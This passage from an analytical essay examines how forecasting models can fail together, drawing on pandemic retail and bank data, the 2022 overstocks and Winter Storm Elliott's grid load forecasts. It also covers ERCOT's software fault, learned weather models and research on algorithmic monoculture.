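Instacart and DoorDash may both have been right, because they were forecasting different things. Whether a shop has flour today depends heavily on the last few days. Restaurant orders also follow daily, weekly and seasonal cycles, which a longer record captures better, and DoorDash's model already received recent demand as an input. After a period of rapid growth, that input often led the model to over-forecast, because it had learned that new demand tends to exceed past demand. Removing some of the inputs for past demand made the forecasts worse, so the team kept them.

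Delivery companies could all run short of drivers at once if their models all under-forecast demand and they competed for the same workers. Instacart added hundreds of thousands of shoppers during the pandemic, which suggests that the supply of available workers was far from exhausted. But lockdowns had put many people out of work, and recruiting would have been harder if orders had surged during a period of full employment.

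### A survey of banks

In August 2020, the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. About 35% reported worse model performance, according to the Bank's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). That is about nine of the 26 banks in the sample, but the 26 together held around 88% of all UK bank assets.

The survey recorded only whether the effect was small or large, not the direction of the errors. Nine banks with worse models might therefore have erred in different directions or at different times. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) suggests that rising unemployment and delayed mortgage payments forced banks to recalibrate both their machine-learning models and their traditional ones, so the problem may not have been specific to machine learning.

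Banks used machine learning widely, and about two thirds of those surveyed did not report that their models had become worse. This is some evidence against the claim that automation was in a tailspin, though it may not apply to retailers, because a bank's lending model and a shop's stock model do different jobs.

Some banks became more cautious at the same time. JPMorgan Chase, for example, raised its minimum credit score for new mortgages to 700 and its minimum down payment to 20%. *MIT Sloan Management Review* attributes such changes to a lack of valid data. Borrowers who faced several stricter lenders at once would have experienced the changes as a joint failure, even though bank managers had chosen the new rules.

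### The overstocks of 2022

In spring 2022, many retailers had the opposite problem. Target, Walmart and other large American retailers reported that their inventories had grown much faster than their sales. That June, Target announced that it would cut prices and cancel orders. Customers had bought furniture, electronics and other goods for the home during the pandemic, and many were now spending more on travel and going out.

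Forecasts fitted to pandemic demand could have caused such an overstock. Beal told The Verge in April 2020 that he would probably not want to use that period to predict the following year. The managers interviewed by *MIT Sloan Management Review* also had to decide whether to delete the unusual data, keep them or replace them with estimates. The overstock could also have come from managers ordering too much and ships arriving late.

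An invented example illustrates why the total stock doesn't show how much each cause contributed. A retailer sold 1,500 desks in spring 2021, and its model forecasts 1,500 for spring 2022. A manager orders 1,800 for fear of shortages. Another 600 desks, ordered for the previous autumn, arrive months late. Customers buy only 1,100.

| Cause | Unsold desks |
|---|---|
| Forecast too high (1,500 against 1,100) | 400 |
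| Manager's extra order | 300 |
| Late delivery | 600 |
| Total | 1,300 |

The forecast accounts for less than a third of the surplus. An outsider, seeing only the 1,300 unsold desks, could easily blame the model for all of them. Dividing the blame requires the model's original recommendation, the manager's order and the delivery dates. The causes can also interact. A manager who expects long delays has to order further ahead, which makes forecast errors more likely, and shortages encourage the inflated orders of the rationing game.

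The overstocks are therefore good evidence that many retailers had too much stock at the same time, but weak evidence that learned models caused it. How much of the surplus came from forecasts fitted to pandemic demand is uncertain. Whatever the cause, the shared timing probably made the surplus more expensive, because retailers usually clear unwanted stock by cutting prices, and this works less well when competitors are discounting the same goods.

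### Travel times and shared detours

A relation shift also affected navigation models in 2020. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) reports that worldwide traffic fell by up to 50% when the lockdowns began. Google responded by prioritizing traffic patterns from the previous two to four weeks over older ones.

Lau says that Google's travel-time predictions had been consistently accurate for more than 97% of trips, but does not define "accurate" or give a separate figure for the lockdowns. With fewer cars on the road, travel times predicted from the old traffic patterns would mostly have been too long. Drivers who arrive early have little reason to complain, so large errors of this kind could have done almost no harm.

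Live traffic data would have limited the errors on many trips. Google explains that predictions for short routes depend mainly on current traffic, while predictions for the distant parts of long routes and for roads with few live signals rely more on past patterns. A lockdown could have weakened both sources on a quiet road, because fewer drivers were sending data and the old patterns no longer applied.

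Navigation can also go wrong without any inaccurate measurement, because a service that gives every driver the same advice can fill the road it recommends. Suppose a crash closes a motorway and 2,000 cars an hour need another route. In this invented example, there are two detours:

- Detour A takes 20 minutes when empty.
- Detour B takes 25 minutes when empty.

Each detour takes one minute longer for every 100 diverted cars an hour. At the moment of the crash, Detour A takes 20 minutes and Detour B takes 25, so a service that chooses the fastest route for each driver separately sends everyone to Detour A. Detour A then takes 40 minutes, while Detour B would still take 25. If the service now sends all new drivers to Detour B, that route slows to 45 minutes. The advice can keep switching between the two, because each update responds to a jam that the previous one caused.

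The two routes take the same time when 1,250 cars use Detour A and 750 use Detour B. Every trip then takes 32.5 minutes, 7.5 minutes less than if everyone had chosen Detour A. A service could achieve this split by giving different drivers different advice, or by including the effect of its own advice in its predictions.

Competing services make this harder. Suppose two services each guide half the drivers. One divides its 1,000 cars correctly, sending 625 to Detour A and 375 to Detour B, but the other sends all 1,000 to Detour A. Detour A then takes 36.25 minutes and Detour B takes 28.75. The first service can reduce the imbalance only if it anticipates or quickly measures what the other is doing. Their models may be entirely separate, but both services respond in the same way to the same live traffic.

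Fast correction is usually navigation's main protection, but it helps less here because drivers already on a detour may be unable to turn round. An evacuation could be particularly difficult because many people would be leaving at once with few roads open.

This mechanism remains hypothetical. Lau describes how Google Maps looks for a quieter route when it predicts heavy traffic, but does not say whether the predictions include the effect of that advice. Neither Lau nor Google documents several services' routing models failing together in an extreme event. The case for joint failure is therefore much weaker for navigation than for retail, where the bullwhip effect is well established and at least one retailer reportedly ordered in response to a false signal.

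### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

Southwest Airlines cancelled more than 16,000 flights between 21 and 31 December 2022. The disruption began with Winter Storm Elliott, which also caused emergencies on several American power grids. Other large airlines cancelled many flights at the height of the storm, but most had largely recovered by 27 December. Southwest was still cancelling more than half of its flights that day.

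Southwest's crew-scheduling system was a conventional optimisation program, not a learned model. It matched pilots and flight attendants to flights within limits on their working hours. As cancellations mounted, crews and aircraft ended up in the wrong cities, and the airline lost track of where many of its employees were. Staff had to reassign crews by hand, and some crew members waited for hours on the phone. New cancellations made the plans out of date before staff could finish them.

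The storm was a common cause of the first cancellations across the industry. At Southwest, the disruption then cascaded within the company because each cancelled flight could leave the next one without a crew. Southwest needed a faster way to locate its crews and rebuild their schedules. Retraining would not have helped, because the system had no learned relationships to update. Popular accounts of an algorithm failing in extreme weather are partly right, but the cascade did not involve a forecasting error or a joint failure of several airlines' models.

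## Winter Storm Elliott and neighbours short of power together

Winter Storm Elliott crossed the eastern two-thirds of the United States between 21 and 26 December 2022. It is the documented case that comes closest to fitting the full argument, because load forecasts on neighbouring grids were too low on the same days and the grids then had little power to send each other. But power plants also failed in record numbers, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortage the forecasts caused.

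The main account is *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), by FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. The storm was about 2,000 miles wide, and temperatures fell unusually fast. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, reported a drop of 46 °F (26 °C) in five hours. Six grid operators in the Southeast shed load, and their largest cuts add up to more than 5,400 MW. This was the largest controlled load shedding on record in the Eastern Interconnection, the grid serving most of the continent east of the Rockies, apart from Texas and Quebec.

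### Forecasts and actual peaks

The table compares day-ahead forecasts with actual peaks.

| Operator | Date | Day-ahead forecast | Actual peak | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Power Pool (SPP) | 22 December | about 42,900 MW | 47,157 MW | about −9% |
| ERCOT (Texas) | 22 December | 67,775 MW | 73,658 MW | −8.0% |
| ERCOT (Texas) | 23 December | about 71,000 MW | 73,910 MW | about −4% |
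| MISO (central US) | 23 December | 100,033 MW | 105,916 MW | −5.6% |
| PJM | 23 December | 126,968 MW | 136,010 MW | −6.6% |
| PJM | 24 December | 121,723 MW | 131,113 MW | −7.2% |
| TVA | 23 December | – | 33,425 MW | – |
| Duke Energy Carolinas | – | – | – | about −10% |
| ISO-NE (New England) | 24 December | – | – | close to zero |

The PJM figures come from PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), and those for SPP, ERCOT, MISO and New England come from S&P Global (2023). The two approximate forecasts are calculated from the published percentages. ERCOT blamed part of its error on a recent software upgrade. TVA's peak was a winter record. The Duke figure is the least certain because it comes from *Winter Storm Elliott*, a summary by the consultancy ScottMadden.

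Published figures for PJM's peak load on 23 December range from about 134,800 to 140,500 MW. Part of the difference comes from demand response, in which customers agree to cut their use when PJM asks. PJM estimates that customers cut about 1,100 MW. Forecasts predict load before any such cut, so PJM added it back to get 136,010 MW. The load it served was therefore about 134,900 MW, close to the lowest published figure.

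The highest figure, 140,500 MW, comes from a PJM spokesperson whom S&P Global quoted three months before PJM's report. It does not fit the 8% error given with it, which implies a peak of at most about 138,000 MW. The figure may come from an early estimate that assumed customers cut their use by the full 4,336 MW PJM had expected. That would give about 139,200 MW, but this explanation is a guess.

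PJM gives a peak of 131,113 MW for 24 December in one place and an evening peak of about 136,000 MW in another. The lower figure is more likely to be correct, because load in the hour to 5 p.m. was only 120,183 MW. Sotkiewicz's *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance* also lists an early forecast of 119,745 MW for 8 a.m. with an error of −8.62%, which implies a load of about 131,000 MW. If the higher figure were correct, the day-ahead error would be −10.5%.

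FERC and NERC's *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023), a presentation of the inquiry's findings, reports that day-ahead forecasts were a combined 17,773 MW too low for 23 December and 10,033 MW too low for 24 December. Forecasts made two days ahead of 23 December were 23,047 MW too low, so another day of updates removed less than a quarter of the error. The worst forecast for the 23rd, from an unnamed operator, was 11.6% too low. The largest error reported for the 24th is 5.0%, but PJM put its own error at 7.2%, so the inquiry probably used a different version of PJM's forecast.

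These errors are stronger evidence than the lockdown errors for the third premise, that forecasts err in the same direction, because most of the operators under-forecast demand when they needed more power.

New England's peak forecast was almost exactly right. An ISO-NE spokesperson told S&P Global that New Englanders rely less on electric heating and that temperatures there may have been closer to normal, so the models had more comparable data. ISO-NE had more trouble outside the peak hours, when it was colder than forecast, and it declared an energy emergency despite the accurate peak forecast.

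### No comparable day in the data

PJM combines several models, all trained on three years of data. For Elliott, that data ran from mid-2019 to mid-2022, which excluded the severe cold of January 2014 and January 2018. PJM told S&P Global that its model "had never seen the conditions that occurred on Dec. 23", a combination of a sudden temperature drop, a holiday and a weekend. In some areas the temperature fell 29 °F (16 °C) in 12 hours, compared with PJM's previous record of 22 °F (12 °C) in 2014. Christmas Eve had last fallen on a Saturday in 2016, before the training data began.

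Other operators gave similar explanations. MISO looked through its past Decembers and found no day with temperatures close to those expected on 23 December. SPP lacked data on extreme wind chill.

TVA's seasonal forecast also used regressions trained on three years of data, according to FERC and NERC. One input is a weighted average of the last 72 hours' temperatures, which lags behind a sudden drop, as yesterday's load did in the earlier worked example. TVA's day-ahead model may have worked differently, but PJM and TVA had separately chosen the same short training period. This is good evidence for the first premise, that operators fit their models to similar ordinary periods.

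Older data can be misleading where customers have changed how they heat their homes, as in Texas. But PJM looked for a switch to electric heating that could explain its under-forecasts and found no significant one. This suggests that PJM's problem was mainly an input shift, and that data from older cold days would still have been useful.

PJM's staff also adjusted the forecasts by hand. On 22 December they raised the next day's peak from 124,600 to about 127,000 MW, which reduced the error by about a fifth. Their adjustment for the 24th seems to have increased the error, from −5.4% to −7.2%. Load on the 23rd was running below forecast while they prepared it, and they concluded that the holiday was lowering demand and would continue to do so. They therefore lowered the preliminary forecast from 124,000 to 121,723 MW.

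The adjustment was reasonable given the evidence PJM's team had. PJM had usually over-forecast in past holiday periods, and the team had changed its methods to correct for that. But the cold front was still arriving, and the next forecast error was in the opposite direction from the latest one. An operator that updates its forecast from live load can be misled in the same way. This makes the fourth premise, that operators act before anyone corrects the error, more plausible in a fast-moving storm.

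### Weather errors and load-model errors

A load forecast can fail because the weather forecast was wrong or because the model misjudged how customers would respond to the weather. If f is the load model, the total error splits into two parts:

forecast − actual load = [f(forecast weather) − f(actual weather)] + [f(actual weather) − actual load].

The first bracket is the weather error and the second is the load-model error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model forecasts 127,000 MW, but gives 131,000 MW when rerun with the actual weather, and the actual load is 136,000 MW. The weather forecast then accounts for 4,000 MW of the forecast error and the load model for the other 5,000 MW, which is the only part that retraining the load model can reduce.

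FERC and NERC found that actual low temperatures differed from the forecasts, and that the models lacked recent examples of similar cold over a holiday weekend. They did not say how many megawatts each cause contributed.

The mix of weather-forecast error and load-model error probably varied between operators. An ERCOT vice president said that the cold came "deeper and quicker" than the national weather models had forecast, which suggests a weather-forecast error. PJM named the extreme weather and the holiday as the main causes. SPP suspected that its models had lowered their load forecasts because of predicted snow and ice that never came. If so, the load models may have responded correctly to a wrong weather forecast.

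On 14 December, more than a week before the storm, the National Weather Service warned of severe cold. Operators knew the storm was coming but still underestimated the load.

### How the back-up ran out

An operator that runs short of power may cancel non-firm exports, but firm exports have higher priority. Operators issue energy emergency alerts at levels 1 to 3, and level 3 means that load shedding is imminent or under way. The sequence below combines chronologies from FERC, NERC and PJM. LG&E/KU refers to two sister utilities in Kentucky that run their grid jointly. All times are Eastern.

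| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 December, 6:12 a.m. | TVA has lost over 5,000 MW of plants and declares level 3. Duke, Southern Company, PJM and MISO send emergency power. |
| 9–10 a.m. | PJM exports almost 11,000 MWh in one hour. |
| 10:31 a.m. | TVA sheds more than 1,500 MW. PJM has had to reduce its emergency supply because of an overloaded transmission facility. |
| Shortly after 4 p.m. | PJM starts cutting non-firm exports as its own plants fail. |
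| 4:29 p.m. | PJM cancels a 400 MW export to LG&E/KU. TVA's reserve-sharing group replaces it. |
| 4:57–5:05 p.m. | PJM asks its northeastern neighbours for 1,500 MW of shared reserve. |
| 5:18 p.m. | TVA returns to level 3. |
| About 6 p.m. | TVA can no longer spare the 400 MW, and LG&E/KU sheds more than 300 MW. |
| 24 December, 4:20–4:25 a.m. | PJM loses another 1,400 MW of plants. The frequency of the whole interconnection falls to 59.936 Hz, just below its trigger limit. |
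| 4–8 a.m. | PJM cuts non-firm exports and then firm ones. |
| 7–8 a.m. | PJM, usually an exporter, imports about 2,800 MWh on balance. |

TVA shed load again early on 24 December, cutting up to 3,000 MW, or about 10% of its peak. Duke's two companies in the Carolinas cut off up to 1,900 MW, and about 500,000 customers lost power at some point. Two smaller operators in South Carolina cut less than 100 MW each, for 9 and 17 minutes. PJM came close to shedding load but did not.

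LG&E/KU's case looks most like a cascade. It had lost about 900 MW early that afternoon because of low gas pressure, and more plants failed later. It covered part of the loss with 400 MW from PJM, and then with power from TVA. The load it shed was smaller than the import it lost, so LG&E/KU might have avoided its first load shedding of this kind if either neighbour had been able to keep supplying it. A year later, the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) opened an investigation that it expected would determine the root causes.

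Helping its neighbours also left PJM with very little water in its pumped-storage plants for the morning peak. Overnight, PJM limited its export cuts because it knew how short of power its southern neighbours were. This left less power for pumping water uphill to refill the plants, as PJM normally does at night.

### Why sharing reserve did not help

If four operators each hold 500 MW of reserve and agree to share it, together they can cover the loss of one 2,000 MW plant. The operator that loses the plant uses its own 500 MW and borrows 1,500 MW from the others. If a cold front instead shuts down 1,000 MW of plants in each operator's area, the group needs 4,000 MW and has only 2,000 MW. Each operator uses its own reserve, is still 500 MW short and has nothing to lend.

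Under-forecasting load has the same effect. If load in each area is also 300 MW higher than forecast, and it is too late to start more plants, each operator is 800 MW short.

The Carolinas Reserve Sharing Group nearly matched this example. Its four members, the two Duke companies and the two smaller South Carolina operators, all shed load on the morning of 24 December. Santee Cooper, one of the smaller members, had relied on the group to cover the loss of a single generating unit and had planned to buy power from neighbours if it lost several at once.

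Seasonal plans had a similar weakness. Before the winter, TVA, LG&E/KU and Santee Cooper each concluded that they could meet a normal winter peak with available plants and imports. Each conclusion could be right on its own, but three utilities can all count on the same 1,000 MW surplus from a neighbour when it can supply only one of them. FERC and NERC recommended that planners in several regions study extreme cold together.

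Sharing still worked where a neighbour was outside the worst of the cold or had spare generating capacity. Southern Company, which serves much of Georgia, Alabama and Mississippi, received emergency power from Florida and passed some on to South Carolina. PJM called on the reserve it shares with its northeastern neighbours five times in two days. That reserve lasts only 30 minutes at a time because it is meant to cover the sudden loss of a plant, but PJM's shortage lasted for hours.

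According to FERC and NERC, operators cancelled most transfers because the sender had lost its own plants, not because lines were congested. Early on 24 December, six operators were at level 3 at once and two more were at level 2. The fifth premise, that each operator's back-up depends on the others being right, therefore held only in part. Operators did depend on their neighbours for back-up, but the neighbours failed to deliver mostly because plants broke down or lacked fuel. Forecasting errors added to the strain.

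### Forecast errors and plant failures compared

Unexpected outages in the Eastern Interconnection peaked on 24 December, with 90,500 MW of generating capacity out of service, not counting plants already out before the storm. That is about nine times the combined under-forecast for that day and five times the one for 23 December.

These ratios understate the gap, because a megawatt of outage removes supply, while a megawatt of under-forecast changes neither load nor supply and only keeps the operator from starting more plants or buying power in time. Correcting the forecast therefore helps only if there are still plants to start or power to buy.

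For the evening of 23 December, PJM expected about 158,000 MW of capacity and peak demand of about 127,000 MW. Between early morning and 6 p.m., outages grew by almost 20,000 MW. PJM identified about 3,000 MW of slow-starting plants that it could not bring online in time, and 1,692 MW under maintenance that it could have recalled with 72 hours' notice.

| Case | Capacity | Peak load | Left for exports and reserve |
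|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's plan | 158,000 MW | 127,000 MW | 31,000 MW |
| What happened | 138,000 MW | 136,000 MW | 2,000 MW |
| Perfect load forecast, same outages | up to 142,700 MW | 136,000 MW | up to 6,700 MW |
| Same load forecast, no further outages | 158,000 MW | 136,000 MW | 22,000 MW |

Without further outages, PJM could have absorbed its whole forecasting error and still had 22,000 MW to spare. A perfect load forecast might have led it to start plants providing up to 4,700 MW more, enough to keep supplying LG&E/KU and perhaps to help TVA. But PJM probably would not have started those plants, because a correct forecast of 136,000 MW would still have shown a margin of 22,000 MW on paper.

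PJM misjudged how many plants would work by more than it misjudged load. Recent experience suggested that 5% to 10% of capacity might fail in bitter cold, but 24% did. Plant owners reported 92% of the forced outages less than an hour ahead or only afterwards. Customers who had promised to cut their use also cut it by much less than PJM expected, about 1,100 MW instead of 4,336 MW on the 23rd and 2,400 MW instead of 7,400 MW on the 24th. A better load-forecasting model would not have corrected these errors, which came from wrong planning assumptions and bad reports from plant owners and demand-response firms.

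TVA's plan for extreme cold allowed for a load of 34,363 MW, above the actual peak of 33,425 MW. The plan also assumed 2,800 MW of unplanned outages, which would have left 33,079 MW of capacity. This was about 350 MW less than the actual peak, and TVA had 1,626 MW of load management to cover the gap. But TVA lost more than 6,000 MW to unplanned outages. Even if its day-ahead forecast error was 11.6%, the largest in the inquiry, the error would have been about 3,900 MW, well below the outages.

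Forecasts may have mattered more at Duke. Its two companies had lost only about 2,000 MW of generating capacity by 8 a.m. on 24 December. Assuming a load of around 20,000 MW at Duke Energy Carolinas, the company's forecast was about 2,000 MW too low if it under-forecast that day's load by 10%, or at most about 1,000 MW too low if the inquiry's maximum of 5.0% for that day is right. Either error is substantial next to the 1,900 MW of load that Duke shed. A better forecast could have prevented much of that shedding if Duke had idle plants it could have started a day earlier, but these figures do not show whether it had any.

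A better load forecast might also have prevented some of the outages, an effect the table does not include. When operators expect higher load, they schedule more plants in advance, so gas plants can buy fuel earlier and crews can warm up equipment before the worst cold. In PJM, 70.5% of the units that had not run for four weeks suffered a forced outage during the storm, a higher rate than among units that had run more recently. Part of the difference may be because operators seldom call on old and unreliable plants, some of which might have failed even if they had been started earlier.

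The inquiry focused mostly on the plants. It attributed 41% of the outages to mechanical and electrical faults, 31% to freezing and 24% to fuel problems, mostly with natural gas. The mechanical and electrical faults became more common as temperatures fell, and more than three quarters of the freezing failures happened at temperatures that the plants could withstand, according to the plants' own documents. FERC (2023) led its announcement of the final report with cold-weather standards for plants and the reliability of gas supplies.

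The inquiry also treated the low load forecasts as a key finding, and one of its eleven recommendations was that operators improve them for extreme cold. A summary by the regional reliability body MRO, *Winter Storm Elliott Report Highlights Reliability Impact to Electric and Natural Gas* (2023), lists both plant outages and higher-than-expected load as causes of the load shedding. FERC and NERC compared Elliott with four other cold-weather emergencies since 2011 and found large plant outages in all five. In four of the five, forecasts were too low for some operators. They also recommended that operators consider committing plants several days before severe cold, taking account of uncertain load, fuel shortages and plant failures together.

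## Shared software, weather models and pretrained forecasters

A storm can make several grid operators' forecasts wrong on the same day, even if the operators share no forecasting components. Their forecasts can also be wrong together because they rely on the same component, such as a vendor's software, a weather forecast or a pretrained model. A fault in a shared component can affect all its users at once, even without an extreme event. But a shared component can also be better than anything its users would have built alone.

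### One vendor, many grid operators

S&P Global reported in 2023 that software from Itron, an American supplier of metering and forecasting systems, forecast about 65% of the peak load of nine North American grid operators. Itron's product page *Expert-backed energy forecasting software solutions*, online in April 2024, claims that 80% of North American grid operators and all Australian ones are customers of the company's forecasting services. The higher percentage isn't evidence of growth, because 80% of nine operators is about seven, and those seven could account for 65% of the peak load.

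Itron holds a yearly forecasting summit for grid operators. Simons, an Itron consultant, wrote in *16th Annual ISO Forecasting Summit Comes to the Second City* that every organisation attending depended on one Itron program, MetrixIDR, for its real-time and day-ahead markets. In another account of the summit, from 2024, Simons wrote that a majority did. Customers are more likely than other operators to attend a vendor's event, so neither statement measures market share.

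Operators that buy the same software may still run different models. They share code, and perhaps default settings and advice, but each can fit its model to its own load. Some also buy from several suppliers. The Southwest Power Pool, for example, uses systems from General Electric (GE) and Enverus as well as its own.

### ERCOT's upgrade in December 2022

On 6 December 2022, just over two weeks before Winter Storm Elliott, ERCOT began using an upgraded version of its Itron software. The upgrade was meant to forecast extreme weather better, and it let staff apply certain error corrections and choose among all the available weather models. It also changed how the software applied holidays. According to ERCOT's public report on the storm (ERCOT, 2023), the forecasts then counted the usual holiday drop in load twice.

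Staff discovered the anomaly in the days before the storm. The forecasts for 23 and 24 December were obviously too low, so ERCOT switched to two back-up models from vendors. Their forecasts were also too low, but by less. Calvin Opheim, an ERCOT forecaster, said that the models in the GE back-up could use only one weather provider and had larger errors than the Itron models would have had without the fault.

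On 20 December, ERCOT forecast a load of 47,961 MW for 8 a.m. on Christmas Day, 21% below the actual load of 60,870 MW. It raised the forecast to 50,523 MW the next day and to 56,804 MW the day after. The second increase, of more than 6,000 MW, may reflect the switch to the back-up models, but the weather forecasts were also changing from one run to the next.

ERCOT and Itron disagreed about the cause. Frank Monforte, Itron's director of forecasting solutions, told S&P Global that "this was not an issue with the software" and that ERCOT had not had a chance to test the enhancements thoroughly. ERCOT blamed the new version but described its main models as internally developed. Both accounts could be right if ERCOT's staff had built their models inside Itron's software and those models already contained a holiday adjustment that the new version applied again. This is a guess. The cause matters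 to Itron's other customers because a fault in Itron's code would have reached everyone who installed the upgrade, while a clash with ERCOT's own settings would have affected only ERCOT.

The fault did not endanger supply. ERCOT's operating reserves never fell below 4,052 MW during the storm, above the 2,300 MW at which it declares an emergency. ERCOT later planned to seek bids for another back-up forecast. GE said it was confident in its software and was helping ERCOT configure it.

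### Why this was a software fault

In a hypothetical example, load on an ordinary weekday would be 60,000 MW, and a model has correctly learned that a holiday lowers it by 5%, to 57,000 MW. If the software running the model applies this reduction twice, it forecasts 54,150 MW, which is 5% too low. It would make this error on any holiday, even in mild weather with an accurate temperature forecast.

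Testing the new version on the previous Christmas would probably have exposed the fault, but no test on past data could have shown how customers would behave in cold that the record did not contain. The two problems also need different remedies. ERCOT had to correct the holiday calculation. Refitting the model could have hidden the fault, because the model could have learned a holiday effect half the true size, which the software would then have applied twice.

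The storm still contributed to ERCOT's errors. The cold front reached the major Texan cities several hours earlier than forecast, and temperatures fell further. In its summary, ERCOT blames the upgrade for most of the gap between forecast and load. But its largest day-ahead error, −8.0%, came on Thursday 22 December, which isn't one of the two days it lists as obviously affected by the double counting. The weather forecast probably caused much of that day's error. The fault also forced ERCOT to rely on less sophisticated models during the coldest Texan weather in 15 years, apart from Uri.

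### Weather forecasts as a shared input

When operators with different load models share a temperature forecast, operator *i*'s error is roughly

*s*ᵢ*w* + *u*ᵢ,

where *w* is the temperature error, *s*ᵢ is the change in forecast load for each degree, and *u*ᵢ is the error of the operator's own load model.

Suppose load changes by 1,000 MW per degree in both areas, the shared temperature error has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and each load model adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1,500 MW. The correlation between the two operators' errors is then

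2,000² / (2,000² + 1,500²) = 0.64.

Buying from a different weather vendor would lower this correlation only if the vendors' errors differed, and vendors often start from similar information. Most learned weather models still rely on conventional weather centres for their starting conditions, so a gap in those conditions can affect both a conventional forecast and several learned ones.

### Learned weather models in record extremes

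A conventional weather model solves physical equations for the atmosphere. A learned weather model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather, and it can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. Because its training data contain few record extremes, it could fail in the same conditions as a learned load model.

An early test, *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024), compared the learned models GraphCast, PanguWeather and FourCastNet with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European weather centre ECMWF. For the February 2021 cold near College Station, Texas, GraphCast and PanguWeather had substantially smaller errors than HRES, but FourCastNet sometimes missed the lowest wind chill by more than 40 °C when forecasting many days ahead. In the Pacific Northwest heatwave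 of June 2021, HRES was more accurate than all three learned models up to 6.5 days ahead.

The direction of the errors matters more to grid operators than the ranking. All four models' long-range forecasts for the morning of 15 February appeared too warm over Texas, which would have made load forecasts too low. GraphCast's and PanguWeather's errors also clustered on 15 to 17 February, largely regardless of when the forecast started, so using both might have given an operator little protection.

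*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison in which HRES consistently beat the leading learned models on such records. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss study finds AI fails to predict extreme weather events*, the learned models predicted temperatures that were too high in record cold and too low in record heat, and they predicted records too rarely. Because load rises in both extremes, both temperature errors would lead operators to under-forecast it.

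Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, replied that this comparison was unfair. The learned models it tested give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, so they estimate the average of the possible outcomes. If there is an 80% chance of −5 °C and a 20% chance of −15 °C, the forecast that minimises expected squared error is −7 °C, so even a model with the correct probabilities would not forecast the severe cold. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes forecast the extreme.

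The comparison used ensembles, which are sets of 50 or more forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. The test covered record heat over land in 2022, defined as temperatures above the 1979–2017 maximum for the place, month and hour.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Observed records per forecast record, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physical model | 39–45% | 1.48 |
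| ECMWF with statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext2 (learned) | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

The physical ensemble forecast too few records, and after statistical correction it forecast too many. The learned ensembles forecast close to the right number. They also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but about half of the station records were still hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physical ensemble.

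Wessel and colleagues make the more useful comparison for a grid operator, who has to plan for the risk of extreme load, not just average load. But they tested only heat in a single year, and Elliott and Uri were winter storms. The result also depends on which reconstruction of past weather is treated as the truth. The two they used contained 622,799 and 795,818 records for 2022, and only 317,268 appeared in both. The learned models inherited the biases of the reconstruction used to train them, so models from competing developers can share a bias if they share training data.

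Training on global data could help a weather model predict local extremes, because a flood or freeze that has never happened in one region may have happened in another. *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, an article from the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, attributes such predictions to learning from other regions. A load model fitted to one operator's customers has no data from other regions to learn from.

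It is unclear how much grid operators already depend on learned weather models. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, a study of Dubai's record rainfall in 2024, reports that operational weather centres are beginning to adopt them. Operators usually buy their weather data, so they may come to rely on a learned model without choosing to. They may also find the model hard to check. Zhang told Physics World that big technology companies are developing some of the newest models and have not made them publicly available.

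### Pretrained load forecasters

A pretrained time-series model is a neural network trained once on a large collection of series, such as electricity loads, retail sales and web traffic. Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos are examples. A user supplies the recent history of a series and receives a forecast, with little or no further training. It is uncertain how many grid operators use such models to forecast load, so the risk of their forecasts failing together is mostly theoretical.

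Two operators that use the same pretrained network unchanged share every learned parameter. If their loads have followed similar patterns, their forecasts will have similar errors, and comparing the forecasts will not reveal those errors. However, sharing some layers of a network across regions made Chen and colleagues' forecasts of electricity load during lockdowns more accurate.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether shared components cause shared failures. They divided the share of people whom every system failed by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 means independence. The ratio was about 9 in the earlier example of two load models that both struggle on extreme days.

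In their experiments on three datasets used to study fairness, systems with shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Sharing a pretrained vision or language model had mixed effects, depending on how they adapted it. Training only a new final layer consistently produced more joint failures than adjusting the whole network. An operator might therefore regain some independence by retraining an entire pretrained forecaster on its own load data. But these experiments involved people, images and text, not storms, and operators that retrain on the same few winters will still have similar data.

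### What a shared record leaves out

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show why shared data is hard to compensate for. If a rare case has probability *p*, a record of *m* independent observations lacks it with probability

(1 − *p*)ᵐ.

When it is missing, all the models trained on that record can fail on it together, however accurate they are otherwise.

Suppose a certain kind of freeze occurs in one winter out of 30. A record of three winters, the length of PJM's training data for Elliott, has a 90% chance of not containing one. The chance is 36% for a record of 30 winters and 1% for a record of about 136. If five operators each had an independent record of 30 winters, the chance that all five lacked the freeze would be only 0.6%. But neighbouring operators have the same winters, so keeping separate records does little to reduce the chance that all of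 them lack it.

Training several models on the same data with different random settings can help when the data contain the needed information but some runs miss it. It helps little when the data are unrepresentative. Cohen and colleagues proved their results for yes-or-no classification, so the exact bounds do not apply to load forecasts. Still, if the training record does not include a freeze, no model fitted to that record can learn from one.

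### A theorem about hiring

The best-known result on monoculture comes from a model of hiring, not of extreme events. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each can use either its own ranking of the candidates or an algorithm's. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

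The theorem has two conditions:

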